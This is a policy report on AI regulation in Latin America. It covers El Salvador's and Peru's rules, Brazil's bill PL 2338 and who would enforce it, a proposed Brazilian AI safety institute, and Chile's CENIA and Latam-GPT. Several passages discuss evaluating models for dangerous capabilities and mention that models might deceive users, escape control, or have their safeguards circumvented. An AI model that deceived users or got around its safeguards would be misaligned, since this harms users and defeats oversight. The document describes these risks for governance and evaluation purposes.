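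El Salvador passed its Ley de Fomento a la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías (law for the promotion of AI and technologies) in 2025 as Decree 234. The law created the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) as the lead authority. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues describe the law as markedly enabling and ANIA's role as promotional. When they wrote in late 2025, the country had no formal AI strategy and mainly aimed to attract technology companies. They present this approach, centred on competitiveness, as an alternative for the region, a view that fits their firm's preference for lighter regulation.

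In June 2026 CELE found that El Salvador's AI law still had no implementing regulation. Companies and citizens therefore had only the text of the law to guide them, much as Peruvians did between 2023 and 2025. El Salvador has an agency devoted to AI, whereas Peru assigned AI to an existing digital government office.

A specialised agency could help because its staff can work on AI full time. But an agency whose main task is to attract companies has little incentive to look for faults in their products, and publishing a damaging test result could make that task harder. Peru has the same conflict in milder form, since SGTD both promotes and supervises AI. Peru's decree at least sets specific duties and dates that outsiders can use to judge the office, and Hiperderecho and CELE have both examined it in detail.

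### Should the law come before the capacity?

The argument for legislating early is that agencies learn by having to comply. Until a law requires it, a pensions office has little reason to ask which of its systems are high risk or who can switch them off. Once there is a deadline, someone has to find out, and the government learns which skills it lacks. On this view, a government that waits for expertise before legislating could wait indefinitely, because ministries don't hire AI auditors until they have systems to audit.

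Peru offers some support for this. ONP's policy includes the kind of AI management system that the decree requires of public bodies developing AI, so the requirement probably influenced the policy. SUNAT's committee acted under a specific article. Agencies might have adopted policies anyway as they used more AI, but probably not with these features.

The counterargument is that rules go unenforced without staff. In an interview for the International Bar Association (Deslandes, 2026, *Artificial intelligence*), Chilean lawyer Andrea Saffie warns that EU-style duties "can strain regulators with limited resources" and push innovation into the informal economy. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues fear that the region's rules will become symbolic because institutions lack technical resources and coordinate poorly. Having a law may also make it politically harder to justify spending more, since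 the government can claim to have already dealt with AI.

Peru's agencies have so far learned to write policies and assign responsibilities, which favours the original argument on administration. But this work does not teach anyone to find a hidden bias in a credit model or to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, which favours the reply on technical expertise. Those skills require engineers, access to systems and time, and the decree funds none of them. Brazil has spent years debating its bill, which does not train engineers either.

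The order therefore matters less than whether the law is funded. Peru's staggered deadlines would have been a good way to build capacity if each had come with new posts, starting with the sectors where mistakes do the most harm. Even without new funding, SGTD could use its existing power to request the records that the largest banks have had to keep since September 2026, and publish what it learns. Trying to assess those records would give it a realistic idea of how many specialists it needs.

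## Brazil's AI bill and the authorities that would enforce it

Brazil's PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is the most detailed AI bill in Latin America, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has had it since March 2025. The bill would go further than Peru's decree in two ways that matter for AI safety: it would put duties on developers of general-purpose models and let regulators fine companies for breaking its rules.

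### From a commission of jurists to the Chamber

The bill was a response to PL 21/2020, a short bill of principles that the Chamber of Deputies had passed. According to The Brazilian Report, senators thought the earlier bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough. They appointed a commission of legal experts under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice. The commission worked through 2022 and delivered a replacement text that December, which Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed as PL 2338 in 2023.

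A temporary Senate committee rewrote the bill several times in 2024. *Complementação de voto*, by Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur who drafted the text for a vote, lists thirteen hearings and amendments numbered up to 148. When the committee heard a newly negotiated text on 28 November, an article in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, accused the government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference. The committee approved the bill on 5 December, after the government and the opposition, which had been fighting over provisions on disinformation, reached a deal. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes cut some passages to get the text through. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of individual votes, though Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* names three senators who declared their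 opposition.

Stones Law's *Brazil Senate Advances Discussions on Bill to Regulate AI Use* explains that the Chamber's president set up a special committee on 29 April 2025 because six standing committees had a claim to the bill. The special committee held twelve hearings between May and September. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that 33.1% of the outside speakers came from business, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The mix varied considerably by subject. At the hearing on who should govern AI, 57% of speakers were government officials and none was an academic.

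On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, citing the unfinished report of the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, and the need for an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The agreement matters because any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

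Meanwhile, in June the Chamber's science committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which covers human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Both subjects overlap with PL 2338. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) listed PL 2338 as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached.

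PL 2338 is almost certainly still pending in the Chamber. The elections ended with a presidential runoff on 25 October, and *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the bill as before the Chamber on 5 November. In early December the Chamber finished voting on a different digital bill, on competition in digital markets, but a few news searches found no vote on PL 2338. The present deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point, but PL 2338 should survive because bills that came from the Senate are exempt. Its special committee will end with the term, and the new deputies will have to decide who takes over the committee's work.

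### What the Senate text requires

The latest complete version of the bill is the text the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal, 2024), and Ribeiro's report could change any part of it. The Senate text sorts uses of AI by risk, as the region's other European-style bills do, and adds separate duties for general-purpose and generative systems.

Those duties depend on "systemic risk". In the bill as filed (Senado Federal, 2023), the phrase appears in a general principle about preventing harm. In late 2024, Gomes changed the text so that only general-purpose systems with systemic risk would carry the extra obligations. Article 4 of the Senate text defines systemic risk as potential negative effects from a general-purpose and generative system "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten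 the right to life, so it could meet this definition. But the definition doesn't include a test of what a model can do or mention loss of control.

Under Article 29 of the bill, a foreign company that wants to sell a new chatbot in Brazil must first assess the system's risks itself, including any systemic risk. If it finds systemic risk, Article 30 requires it to describe the model, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, publish a summary of the training data, and write instructions that other companies can understand. If it finds no systemic risk, these extra duties do not apply unless a regulator reclassifies the system.

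That last duty is weak because the article does not name any tests, requires them only "as appropriate and technically feasible", and does not prevent the company from releasing a model with severe remaining risks, as long as it has documented them. The bill is stricter with public bodies. Under Article 23, they must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in their impact assessment.

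The text also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. Gomes widened this exemption to make clear that the law mainly regulates the use of AI. The exemption makes sense for university laboratories, but it also means the law would not cover a powerful model that a frontier developer's staff may already be using inside the company before release. A Brazilian regulator would have trouble regulating that work abroad in any case.

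Articles 25 to 28 require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants or helping doctors with diagnoses. The developer or the organisation using the system must carry it out before the system goes on the market and update it afterwards. It must record the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures taken to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer shares the assessment with the regulator, and the conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets. The assessment would be a good way to find out whether a diagnostic tool fails more often for some patients, but it is not designed to discover whether the underlying model would deceive its users or help with a cyberattack.

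Article 42 would require companies to report serious incidents to their sector's regulator. It covers risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of rights or of the democratic process. The regulator could order a company to reverse or limit the damage. However, the reporting duty begins only after the regulator has set a deadline and defined what counts as severe, so a slow regulator could leave its whole sector with no duty to report. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring developers, distributors and organisations using AI to tell the regulator immediately if they discover an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights in a system already in use.

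Article 13 bans AI in autonomous weapons, defined as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This departs from an earlier draft, which several groups found surprisingly permissive on such weapons in comments that the rights coalition Direitos na Rede (2024) published in May 2024. However, Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence from the entire law. The ban would therefore apply to the police and private security firms but not to weapons built only for the armed forces, which are the most likely buyers.

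The bill addresses loss of control only indirectly. Article 8 requires that people be able to understand high-risk systems and intervene in them, but it lifts the requirement where supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company finds an effective alternative. It seems unwise to exempt a system because nobody can supervise it. Article 15 is more promising because it lets regulators add new high-risk uses if a system is so opaque that people struggle to control it, or if it could do systemic damage, for example to cybersecurity. A regulator that understood autonomous agents could use this power without waiting for Congress.

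### Objections from industry and rights groups

Not all businesses oppose a law. In a study of the Senate text, the Minas Gerais industry federation complains that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty and asks for clear regulation that also promotes innovation (FIEMG (2025)). The disagreement is over how much the law should require before any harm occurs. Senators sympathetic to concerns about such requirements proposed deleting the preliminary risk assessment, exempting the design and development stages, and removing AI systems used in the courts from the high-risk list if a person supervises them.

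Gomes rejected all three, replying to the last that supervision may not lower the risk, because people may trust a system's output without questioning it. But Gomes did make concessions elsewhere. For most systems, the preliminary assessment became good practice rather than a legal duty. Large-scale use no longer counted towards a high-risk classification, and sector regulators gained more say. Gomes described the result as less precautionary than Europe's law and more reliant on checks after the event. Companies that still call it a copy of the European model are therefore objecting as much to an earlier draft as to the present one.

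A second dispute is whether to regulate foundation models or only the systems built on them. Rodrigues and colleagues record that someone at the hearings compared the two to an engine and a car. The comparison supports regulating the car, since the same engine can go into an ambulance or a racing car and the danger depends on which. This reasoning works for many harms, such as a biased hiring tool, but not for a fault in the model that every product inherits, because a clinic that buys a chatbot cannot retrain the model behind it and usually cannot inspect it either. Engines also have to pass their own tests. The Senate chose to regulate both, but the model more lightly, which is reasonable in principle, although Article 30 is too light.

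Another obstacle to the bill is a dispute over paying authors and publishers. Caldero reports that the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, and speakers in the Chamber disagreed on whether training a model should require payment or only commercial use. The dispute has little to do with safety, but the safety provisions cannot pass until the Chamber settles it or removes the payment requirement.

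Rights groups think the bill makes too many concessions, and their main complaint in 2024 was about police use of facial recognition. The Senate text bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, searches for missing people, crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives. Gomes refused to drop the ban, pointing out that the systems' errors fall most heavily on already marginalised groups. The same evidence supports the rights groups' objection to the exceptions, since a judge's approval does not reduce the risk of a false match.

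Direitos na Rede (2025) also warned the Chamber that if small companies get lighter duties, a large group could let start-ups develop high-risk systems and then buy them, avoiding the obligations during development. The usual reply is that start-ups cannot afford a compliance department. Both concerns are fair, and requiring full compliance from the date of purchase would largely address them.

### How enforcement would work

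The bill would create a National System for Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA), made up largely of existing institutions. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate it. Regulators such as the central bank, the health regulator Anvisa and the telecoms regulator Anatel would each be responsible for AI in their own sector. A permanent council, Cria, would bring the regulators together, and a committee of experts and scientists, Cecia, would advise them.

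A company that wants to sell hospitals a system for reading X-rays, for example, would have to follow rules from both ANPD and Anvisa. ANPD would first issue general rules on what an impact assessment must contain and how to report an incident. Anvisa would then write the specific rules for medical AI and decide which products count as high risk. The company would do its assessment and share it with Anvisa, and the public documents would go into a national database. If a software fault later caused the system to miss a series of tumours, the company would report this to Anvisa, which could order the company to fix it. Regulators could also order an audit, and fines could reach R$50 million per breach.

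The bill rules out any hierarchy between ANPD and Anvisa. ANPD would have more power where no sector regulator exists, because Article 47 makes it the "residual regulator" there, with full authority to write rules, inspect and punish. General-purpose chatbots do not fall under health, banking or telecoms, so ANPD would probably be the main regulator of the companies that sell frontier models in Brazil, as well as coordinating the other regulators.

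This design has a constitutional problem, because in Brazil only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or reassign their duties, and PL 2338 came from a senator. The Senate tried to avoid the problem in Article 45, which "authorises" the executive to establish SIA rather than ordering it to, but still names ANPD as the coordinator. A company facing a fine could have asked the courts to strike the arrangement down. In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government therefore sent Congress its own bill, 6237/2025, to establish the national system on the president's initiative.

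The government's bill was also meant to settle who should be in charge. Speakers at the 2025 hearings still disagreed about whether to create a new regulator or strengthen ANPD and Anatel. A new body could recruit for AI from the start, but it would take years to build and would have to negotiate with every existing agency. Anatel has more engineers and long experience of inspecting large companies, though its expertise is in networks. ANPD knows the law on automated decisions and already deals with the big technology firms. The choice of ANPD is defensible, but bill 6237 cannot do much by itself, because even if Congress passed it first, the system would have no AI law to enforce.

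### Do these bodies have the people?

ANPD has shown that it is willing and able to confront a large AI developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to refuse. The case required legal skill but no model testing, because the question was whether Meta had a valid reason to use the data.

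In September 2025 the government strengthened ANPD by turning it into a full regulatory agency and creating 200 specialist posts. It also made ANPD responsible for enforcing a new law to protect children online, so the new staff will not be able to work only on AI. Data protection specialists are useful for reading impact assessments, but checking a developer's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons requires people who can design a test of that claim or at least see why a test is inadequate. Schwab and colleagues found no public body in Brazil that evaluates AI models.

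Sector regulators are better placed to oversee ordinary high-risk uses of AI. Anvisa already reviews medical software and the central bank supervises how banks manage risk, so both would be extending work they already do. They could start on the bill's impact assessments fairly soon after it became law. ANPD's duties on general-purpose models are the most likely to go unenforced, because ANPD has the least experience in that area and would be regulating the most experienced companies.

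The Senate text would let regulators draw on outside expertise by accrediting bodies to check compliance and giving accredited institutions access to data for audits and research. A university laboratory that tests models in Portuguese could be accredited. The proposed AI safety institute or the AI centre at Inmetro, the national metrology institute, might also do some of the testing. ANPD would still need a few strong specialists of its own to decide what to ask for and to notice when an outside evaluator has missed something.

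### What Brazil already does

Brazil already regulates some uses of AI without PL 2338. The data protection law applies to models trained on personal data, and has been applied to Meta. The judiciary's 72-hour reporting rule for generative AI is more specific than the bill's Article 42. Startupi describes the electoral court's requirements for the 2026 campaign as immediate and severe, even as companies complained of a legal vacuum elsewhere. These rules work because each comes from an institution with clear authority over the people it regulates, but none of these institutions has such authority over how a foreign developer tests a model.

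Rules for public purchasing of AI are less developed. Federal bodies buy AI under a 2022 instruction on information technology contracts in general, which requires a technical study and a risk analysis before the purchase. A ministry can therefore follow the procedure without asking how often a chatbot gives citizens wrong advice. PL 2338 would add guarantees on data access and compatibility between systems, and would require public bodies to publish their preliminary assessments of high-risk systems. A newer proposal, PL 846/2026, covers AI governance in the public sector specifically. The government could require independent tests in its contracts now, without a new law.

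Brazil also has money for AI, though little of it is for oversight. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, which the science ministry launched in July 2024, sets out about R$23 billion (US$4 billion) of spending up to 2028. About R$13.8 billion is for business innovation and R$5.8 billion for infrastructure, including a supercomputer. Public services get about R$1.8 billion and training R$1.2 billion. Support for regulation and governance gets R$103 million, less than half of one per cent of the total. Even that would pay for a capable evaluation team for several years, if the government chose to fund one before the bill passes.

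## The proposal for a Brazilian AI safety institute

The most detailed plan for a Brazilian institute that could test AI models comes from outside government. ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025) proposes an advisory institute called AISO. ITS Rio, which researches technology and society, prepared the report with support from CEBRI, an international relations think tank. AISO is still only a proposal, with no law establishing it and no budget.

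### What the first institutes had in common

The proposal relies heavily on Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which describes the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. All three are technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and none has regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate AI models, using tasks that test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon.

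Araujo and colleagues group the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes improving the tests used to evaluate AI, since the science of evaluation is young. Standards work produces voluntary guidelines for companies. Cooperation brings governments, companies and scientists together to compare methods and agree on the evidence.

ITS Rio and CEBRI expand the first wave to eight by adding Singapore, Canada, France, the EU and South Korea, which makes the group look more uniform than it is. Araujo and colleagues treated the EU's AI Office separately because it regulates companies. France brought existing agencies together without creating a new legal body, while South Korea formed a consortium of companies, universities and research centres under government supervision. Brazil could learn more from France and South Korea than from Britain, because both built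 on existing organisations.

Critics complained that the first institutes were too narrow, duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to the companies whose models they tested. Some of those who found them too narrow wanted more attention to innovation, while others wanted more attention to fairness and bias. The complaint about narrowness became more pressing in February 2025, when Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and excluded bias from its remit. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, quote Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warning that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

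AISO's design addresses all three complaints. The institute would promote the benefits of AI as well as its safety, reuse other bodies' methods, and give several sectors a share in running it. But the design does much more for critics who wanted attention to innovation than for those who wanted attention to fairness.

### How AISO would work

AISO would advise regulators, ministries and companies that asked for help, but would have no power to give orders. ITS Rio and CEBRI want to keep it separate from the enforcement system in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, and from the data protection authority, ANPD. The institute would do work that the existing bodies cannot do, even together.

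Specialists would lead the institute. Members of its governing body would each represent a sector and would also need expertise in AI, and outside researchers would have regular opportunities to contribute. The rationale is that Brazil has too few specialists for every ministry and company to hire its own, so a shared team would make good advice cheaper for all of them.

AISO would also adapt existing tests before writing new ones. It could start with the open-source software library that Britain's institute has released for evaluating models. For example, its staff might translate a set of dangerous chemistry questions into Portuguese, ask Brazilian chemists to check that the translations were as difficult as the originals, and compare a model's answers in the two languages. This would cost far less than designing a new test, and foreign institutes could use the results.

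The report calls AISO a "hub of hubs" because it would connect Brazilian laboratories, regulators and companies with one another and with institutes abroad. Its three functions closely follow those of the first wave of institutes, except that "guided practices" replaces standards. The change is sensible because Inmetro, the national metrology institute, already has a large role in Brazilian standards. AISO would instead publish technical guidelines, run joint tests and help organisations use the same methods.

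The report offers two options for governing the institute. The first is an independent centre run by people from several sectors. No single group could take it over, but officials would find it hard to join formally. The second is a government body that works closely with outsiders. Officials could join this more easily, but it would be harder to raise money from anyone except the state. The report favours an independent body, but people consulted for it wanted that body to have a proper link to a governing body, and the report does not settle the matter.

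### What the plan leaves open

The report's section on Brazil is short and mostly describes the enforcement system in PL 2338. It does not specify AISO's budget, staff numbers or legal form, or how AISO would obtain models to test. On funding, the report says only that participants in its consultations suggested public, private or mixed sources. For mixed funding, they suggested setting up AISO as a science and technology institution or placing it inside an existing one, such as Inmetro.

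The table compares AISO with Britain's institute, using budget and staff figures from 2024.

| | AISO, as proposed | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety and opportunities | Serious AI risks with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Control | Several sectors, with the form undecided | Government department for science and technology |
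| Money | No figure | More than £50 million a year |
| Staff | No figure | More than 30 technical researchers |
| Regulatory powers | None | None |
| Access to models | Not explained | Voluntary agreements with developers |

ITS Rio and CEBRI reproduce the British budget figure from a table by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Araujo and colleagues give a much lower figure of £100 million for the whole period to 2030. If the higher figure is right, Britain's institute gets more than US$65 million a year, over three times what Brazil's AI plan sets aside for regulation and governance over its entire term.

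AISO could be useful with a smaller budget than the British institute's. The American institute began with US$10 million and around a dozen staff, and South Korea planned to spend roughly US$7 million to US$14 million a year. AISO could start smaller still if it concentrated on testing released models in Portuguese. But the proposal sets out principles without a budget. It should have included costs for at least one version, because the work AISO could do depends on the size of its team, and a minister would need a figure to fund it.

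### Could an independent body get models to test?

AISO could test many models without anyone's permission. It could pay to use commercial models like any other customer, and download those whose developers publish their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This access would be enough to measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Portuguese or gives patients bad advice.

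Testing models before release, when a developer can still fix a fault cheaply, is difficult because testers depend on the developer for access. They may also need the developer to provide a version without its usual safeguards, to find out what the model can do if someone gets around them. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of the study by Araujo and colleagues, explains that government status helps the first institutes get access to leading models and gives them more leverage over unwilling companies.

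Even Britain had trouble getting early access to AI models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained commitments from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to share models before release. But according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given such access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common testing rules.

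An independent Brazilian institute would have less leverage than Britain's because it would have no prime minister to negotiate for it, and developers would have little to lose by refusing it access to their models. A formal agreement with ANPD or the science ministry could help, particularly if PL 2338 passed and ANPD could ask developers for their test records. AISO could also work with a foreign institute that already had access, offering native Portuguese speakers and local knowledge in return. The report favours this kind of international cooperation but does not propose it as a way to gain access to models.

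### Microsoft's money and the case for mixed control

CEBRI states in the report that Microsoft partly funded it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services are all members of CEBRI and would have an interest in how AISO tested AI products. These ties do not show that Microsoft influenced AISO's design. AISO's lack of regulatory powers might suit companies, but the first government institutes had none either. The funding is still a good reason to look closely at companies' proposed role in running AISO.

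The proposal's main argument for mixed control is that governments change their minds. Britain renamed and refocused its institute fifteen months after launching it. The American institute came under review after President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks. An institute answerable to universities, civil society and companies as well as the state would be harder for a new government to redirect.

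ITS Rio and CEBRI cite CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, as an example of several sectors governing together. They argue that such bodies build trust and make it easier to share information, but admit that these bodies also tend to be slower and more conservative.

This is a strong argument against leaving AISO to one government, but it is less helpful for limiting companies' influence over the institute. Developers know far more about their own models than other board members would, and some of those members might depend on developers for research grants or computing power. The institute could ask companies for technical advice without letting them vote on which models to test or whether to publish the results, though the report does not propose such a rule.

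### Would "opportunities" weaken the safety work?

The proposal combines the two tasks partly because the same specialists can judge whether a tool is dangerous and whether it is useful, and Brazil has few of them. Politics also favoured the combination, as the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 concentrated on investment and innovation, whereas the first one, at Bletchley Park, had concentrated on risk. Araujo and colleagues had already suggested that institutes with a broader purpose might appeal more to developing countries.

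The report is less convincing when it points to an imbalance between the many instruments for dealing with AI risk, such as benchmarks and adversarial tests, and the few for encouraging innovation, mainly funding and lighter rules. Brazil's national AI plan allocates more than 130 times as much money to business innovation as to regulation and governance, so a new institute does not need to correct a shortage of support for innovation.

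The two tasks would sometimes conflict. Suppose AISO helped a Brazilian start-up adapt a language model for clinics, then found that the product gave dangerous advice on medicine doses for children. Publishing the result would protect patients but damage a project AISO had supported. El Salvador's AI agency and Peru's digital government office face the same conflict.

Testing can also create opportunities without any promotion. A hospital is more likely to buy a good diagnostic tool if independent tests have shown that it works on Brazilian patients. The first director of South Korea's institute expressed a related view, describing its purpose as reducing the risks that make Korean AI companies less competitive. AISO could define creating opportunities as helping buyers find tools that work, and leave subsidies and promotion to the ministries that already handle them.

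Some people in the consultations wanted AISO to have a narrower task. More than 40 researchers from a global network of technology research centres were consulted in Paris, followed by more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government, at a closed meeting held by CEBRI in Brasília on 20 March 2025. The report's summary of these discussions includes a recommendation that AISO stick to safety and risks, especially "red lines" such as banning AI for mass surveillance. It also includes calls to make Brazil a producer of technology. The report does not choose between the two.

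### Inmetro's centre and the institute announced in Paris

Inmetro already has an AI centre, CIAI, and it is the closest thing Brazil has to a national testing body for AI. An order of 12 February 2025 created the centre within Inmetro's directorate for scientific metrology, the science of measurement. Jornal do Sudoeste's *Inmetro cria seu próprio centro de inteligência artificial aplicada* (2025) reported that the centre would coordinate its work from Inmetro's São Paulo office, train specialists and work with universities and companies. Detailed rules for running it were due within 90 days.

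A presentation by Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center* lists two projects. One checks software that identifies parts of the heart in MRI scans. Inmetro supplies test images, the customer runs the software on them, and Inmetro measures how far the results differ from its reference outlines of the heart. The other studies cyberattacks on electrical grids in which an attacker intercepts and alters the measurements that a control system relies on.

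This is careful technical work on systems where mistakes can hurt people, and few organisations in the region do similar work. But neither project tests a general-purpose model. The MRI method needs a correct answer to measure against, and such an answer does not exist for every way a chatbot might deceive someone or help with an attack. The centre also plans to take its strategic objectives from industry, which may leave out tests that no company wants to pay for. Its proposed advisory committee would include ministries, companies and academics, but the presentation does not mention civil society groups.

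Placing AISO inside Inmetro would give it laboratories, a legal identity and experience in assessing products, and would probably be the quickest way to start. AISO would lose some independence because Inmetro is a federal body, but that would be acceptable if it could choose its own tests and publish the results without a minister's approval.

Kore and Dhawan write that at the Paris summit Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental applications of AI, but they cite no source. A foreign ministry statement on minister Mauro Vieira's part in the summit, reprinted by O Mundo Diplomático, covers his call for inclusive global governance but does not mention an institute. The AISO report does not mention one either, although its authors held a consultation in Paris during the summit. The announcement may have happened, since the statement is brief and covers only one minister, but the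 evidence for it is poor.

Later that year, at the COP30 climate conference in Belém, Brazil's telecoms regulator Anatel and two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, launched the AI Climate Institute. According to the ITU, the institute will teach people in developing countries to design and use AI for climate action. ITS Rio helped to organise its pilot workshop in October 2025 for 25 students from the eight Amazonian countries. The institute planned to begin a two-year programme in 2026 if it could find enough money. It is a training body, and its tasks do not include testing models for dangerous behaviour.

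AISO itself does not appear to have advanced in 2026. In 2025, ITS Rio promoted it abroad by proposing a session for the Internet Governance Forum, and its projects director, Celina Bottino, invited foreign institutions to collaborate. In August that year, CEBRI held a seminar on institutions for AI governance with speakers from ANPD, the science ministry, Google and Microsoft, but the programme for CEBRI's *AI Governance Pathways* (2025) does not mention AISO. Udaya News reported that Brazilian ministers talked about telecoms infrastructure, health care and global governance at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

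### What about systems already in use?

A more basic objection is that safety institutes examine the wrong systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that governments designed them to study frontier models and future dangers, and gave them no mandate to check the algorithms that already allocate welfare or assess patients. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade, while researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin American public services alone. Both authors work with Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the gap they describe is large.

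One of Eticas's audits found a problem that frontier testing, such as asking a chatbot about biological weapons, would miss. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital and found that the system underestimated the risk most often for younger women. Its alarms about patients aged 18 to 39 were correct for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women.

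The objection goes slightly too far in one respect, since the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists evaluations both before and after deployment among the British institute's activities. But testing a model already on sale is different from studying what happens to patients when a hospital uses it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that studying the effects on patients requires access to the hospital's records and staff as well as to the model.

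AISO's design only partly answers them. Its mandate is broad enough to include deployed systems, and one of the bodies the report takes as a reference, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, inspects algorithms that large online platforms already use. But the European centre helps the European Commission enforce a law, while AISO could only ask for access, and a hospital or ministry with something to hide could refuse. Brazil's AI plan also includes a future national centre for algorithmic transparency to promote audits and supervision of systems in use. That centre might suit this work better if the government gives it the necessary access.

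Conditions on public funding could secure that access without making AISO a regulator. The Robot Laura audit took place because the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their support. Brazil's health ministry could put the same condition in its AI contracts and name AISO or Inmetro's centre among the permitted evaluators.

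## Chile: a national AI centre, a regional language model and an AI bill

Chile has had a national AI centre since 2021, while Brazil is debating what kind of AI institute to create. The Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA) has public funding, well-known researchers and, since February 2026, a language model called Latam-GPT. CENIA's main work does not include testing models for dangerous behaviour. Chile's AI bill could create demand for more testing, but the government that took office in March 2026 wants to replace the bill's text.

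### A research centre without regulatory powers

CENIA is a non-profit centre that Chile's national research agency, ANID, funds through its programme for centres of excellence. Most of its researchers come from universities, including the Catholic University and the University of Chile. In the December 2025 TVN interview *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*, Soto divides the centre's work into research, technology transfer and engagement with society. CENIA is the editorial partner of the programme that ran the interview, so this is the centre's own account.

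CENIA has no regulatory powers, but it informs governments through publications such as the ILIA index. Soto's role as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* also links it to research on frontier risks, a connection few institutions in the region have.

### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

Then-president Gabriel Boric launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026 as a step towards technological sovereignty. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," he said, according to SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026). IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reported more than 60 participating institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries. Developers could not download the finished model until 1 June.

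CENIA's main technical document on the release is a model card, a short description of the model and its limits. A copy is on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the model card, CENIA built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1 70B rather than training it from scratch. Llama 3.1 70B is a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, that the American company Meta released in 2024. The team continued its training on about 297 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then fine-tuned it on examples of following instructions and holding a conversation.

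More than 75 institutions helped gather the data, which covers 20 countries and subjects from food and mythology to economics and medicine. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a presentation by the head of the project's pre-training team, lists universities, national libraries and congresses among the sources. Earlier collections of web text had missed many of these sources. The model works in Spanish, Portuguese and English. CENIA planned to add Indigenous languages later, according to a report reprinted by WINK News.

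Florez estimates the computation with a standard formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 1.26 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about an eightieth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Adding Meta's original training on roughly 15 trillion tokens brings the total to about 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the threshold.

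He estimates that this extra training would cost US$360,000 and take six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips. He seems to assume that the chips always run at their theoretical top speed, so a real run would take longer. Training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would have cost an estimated US$1.2 million.

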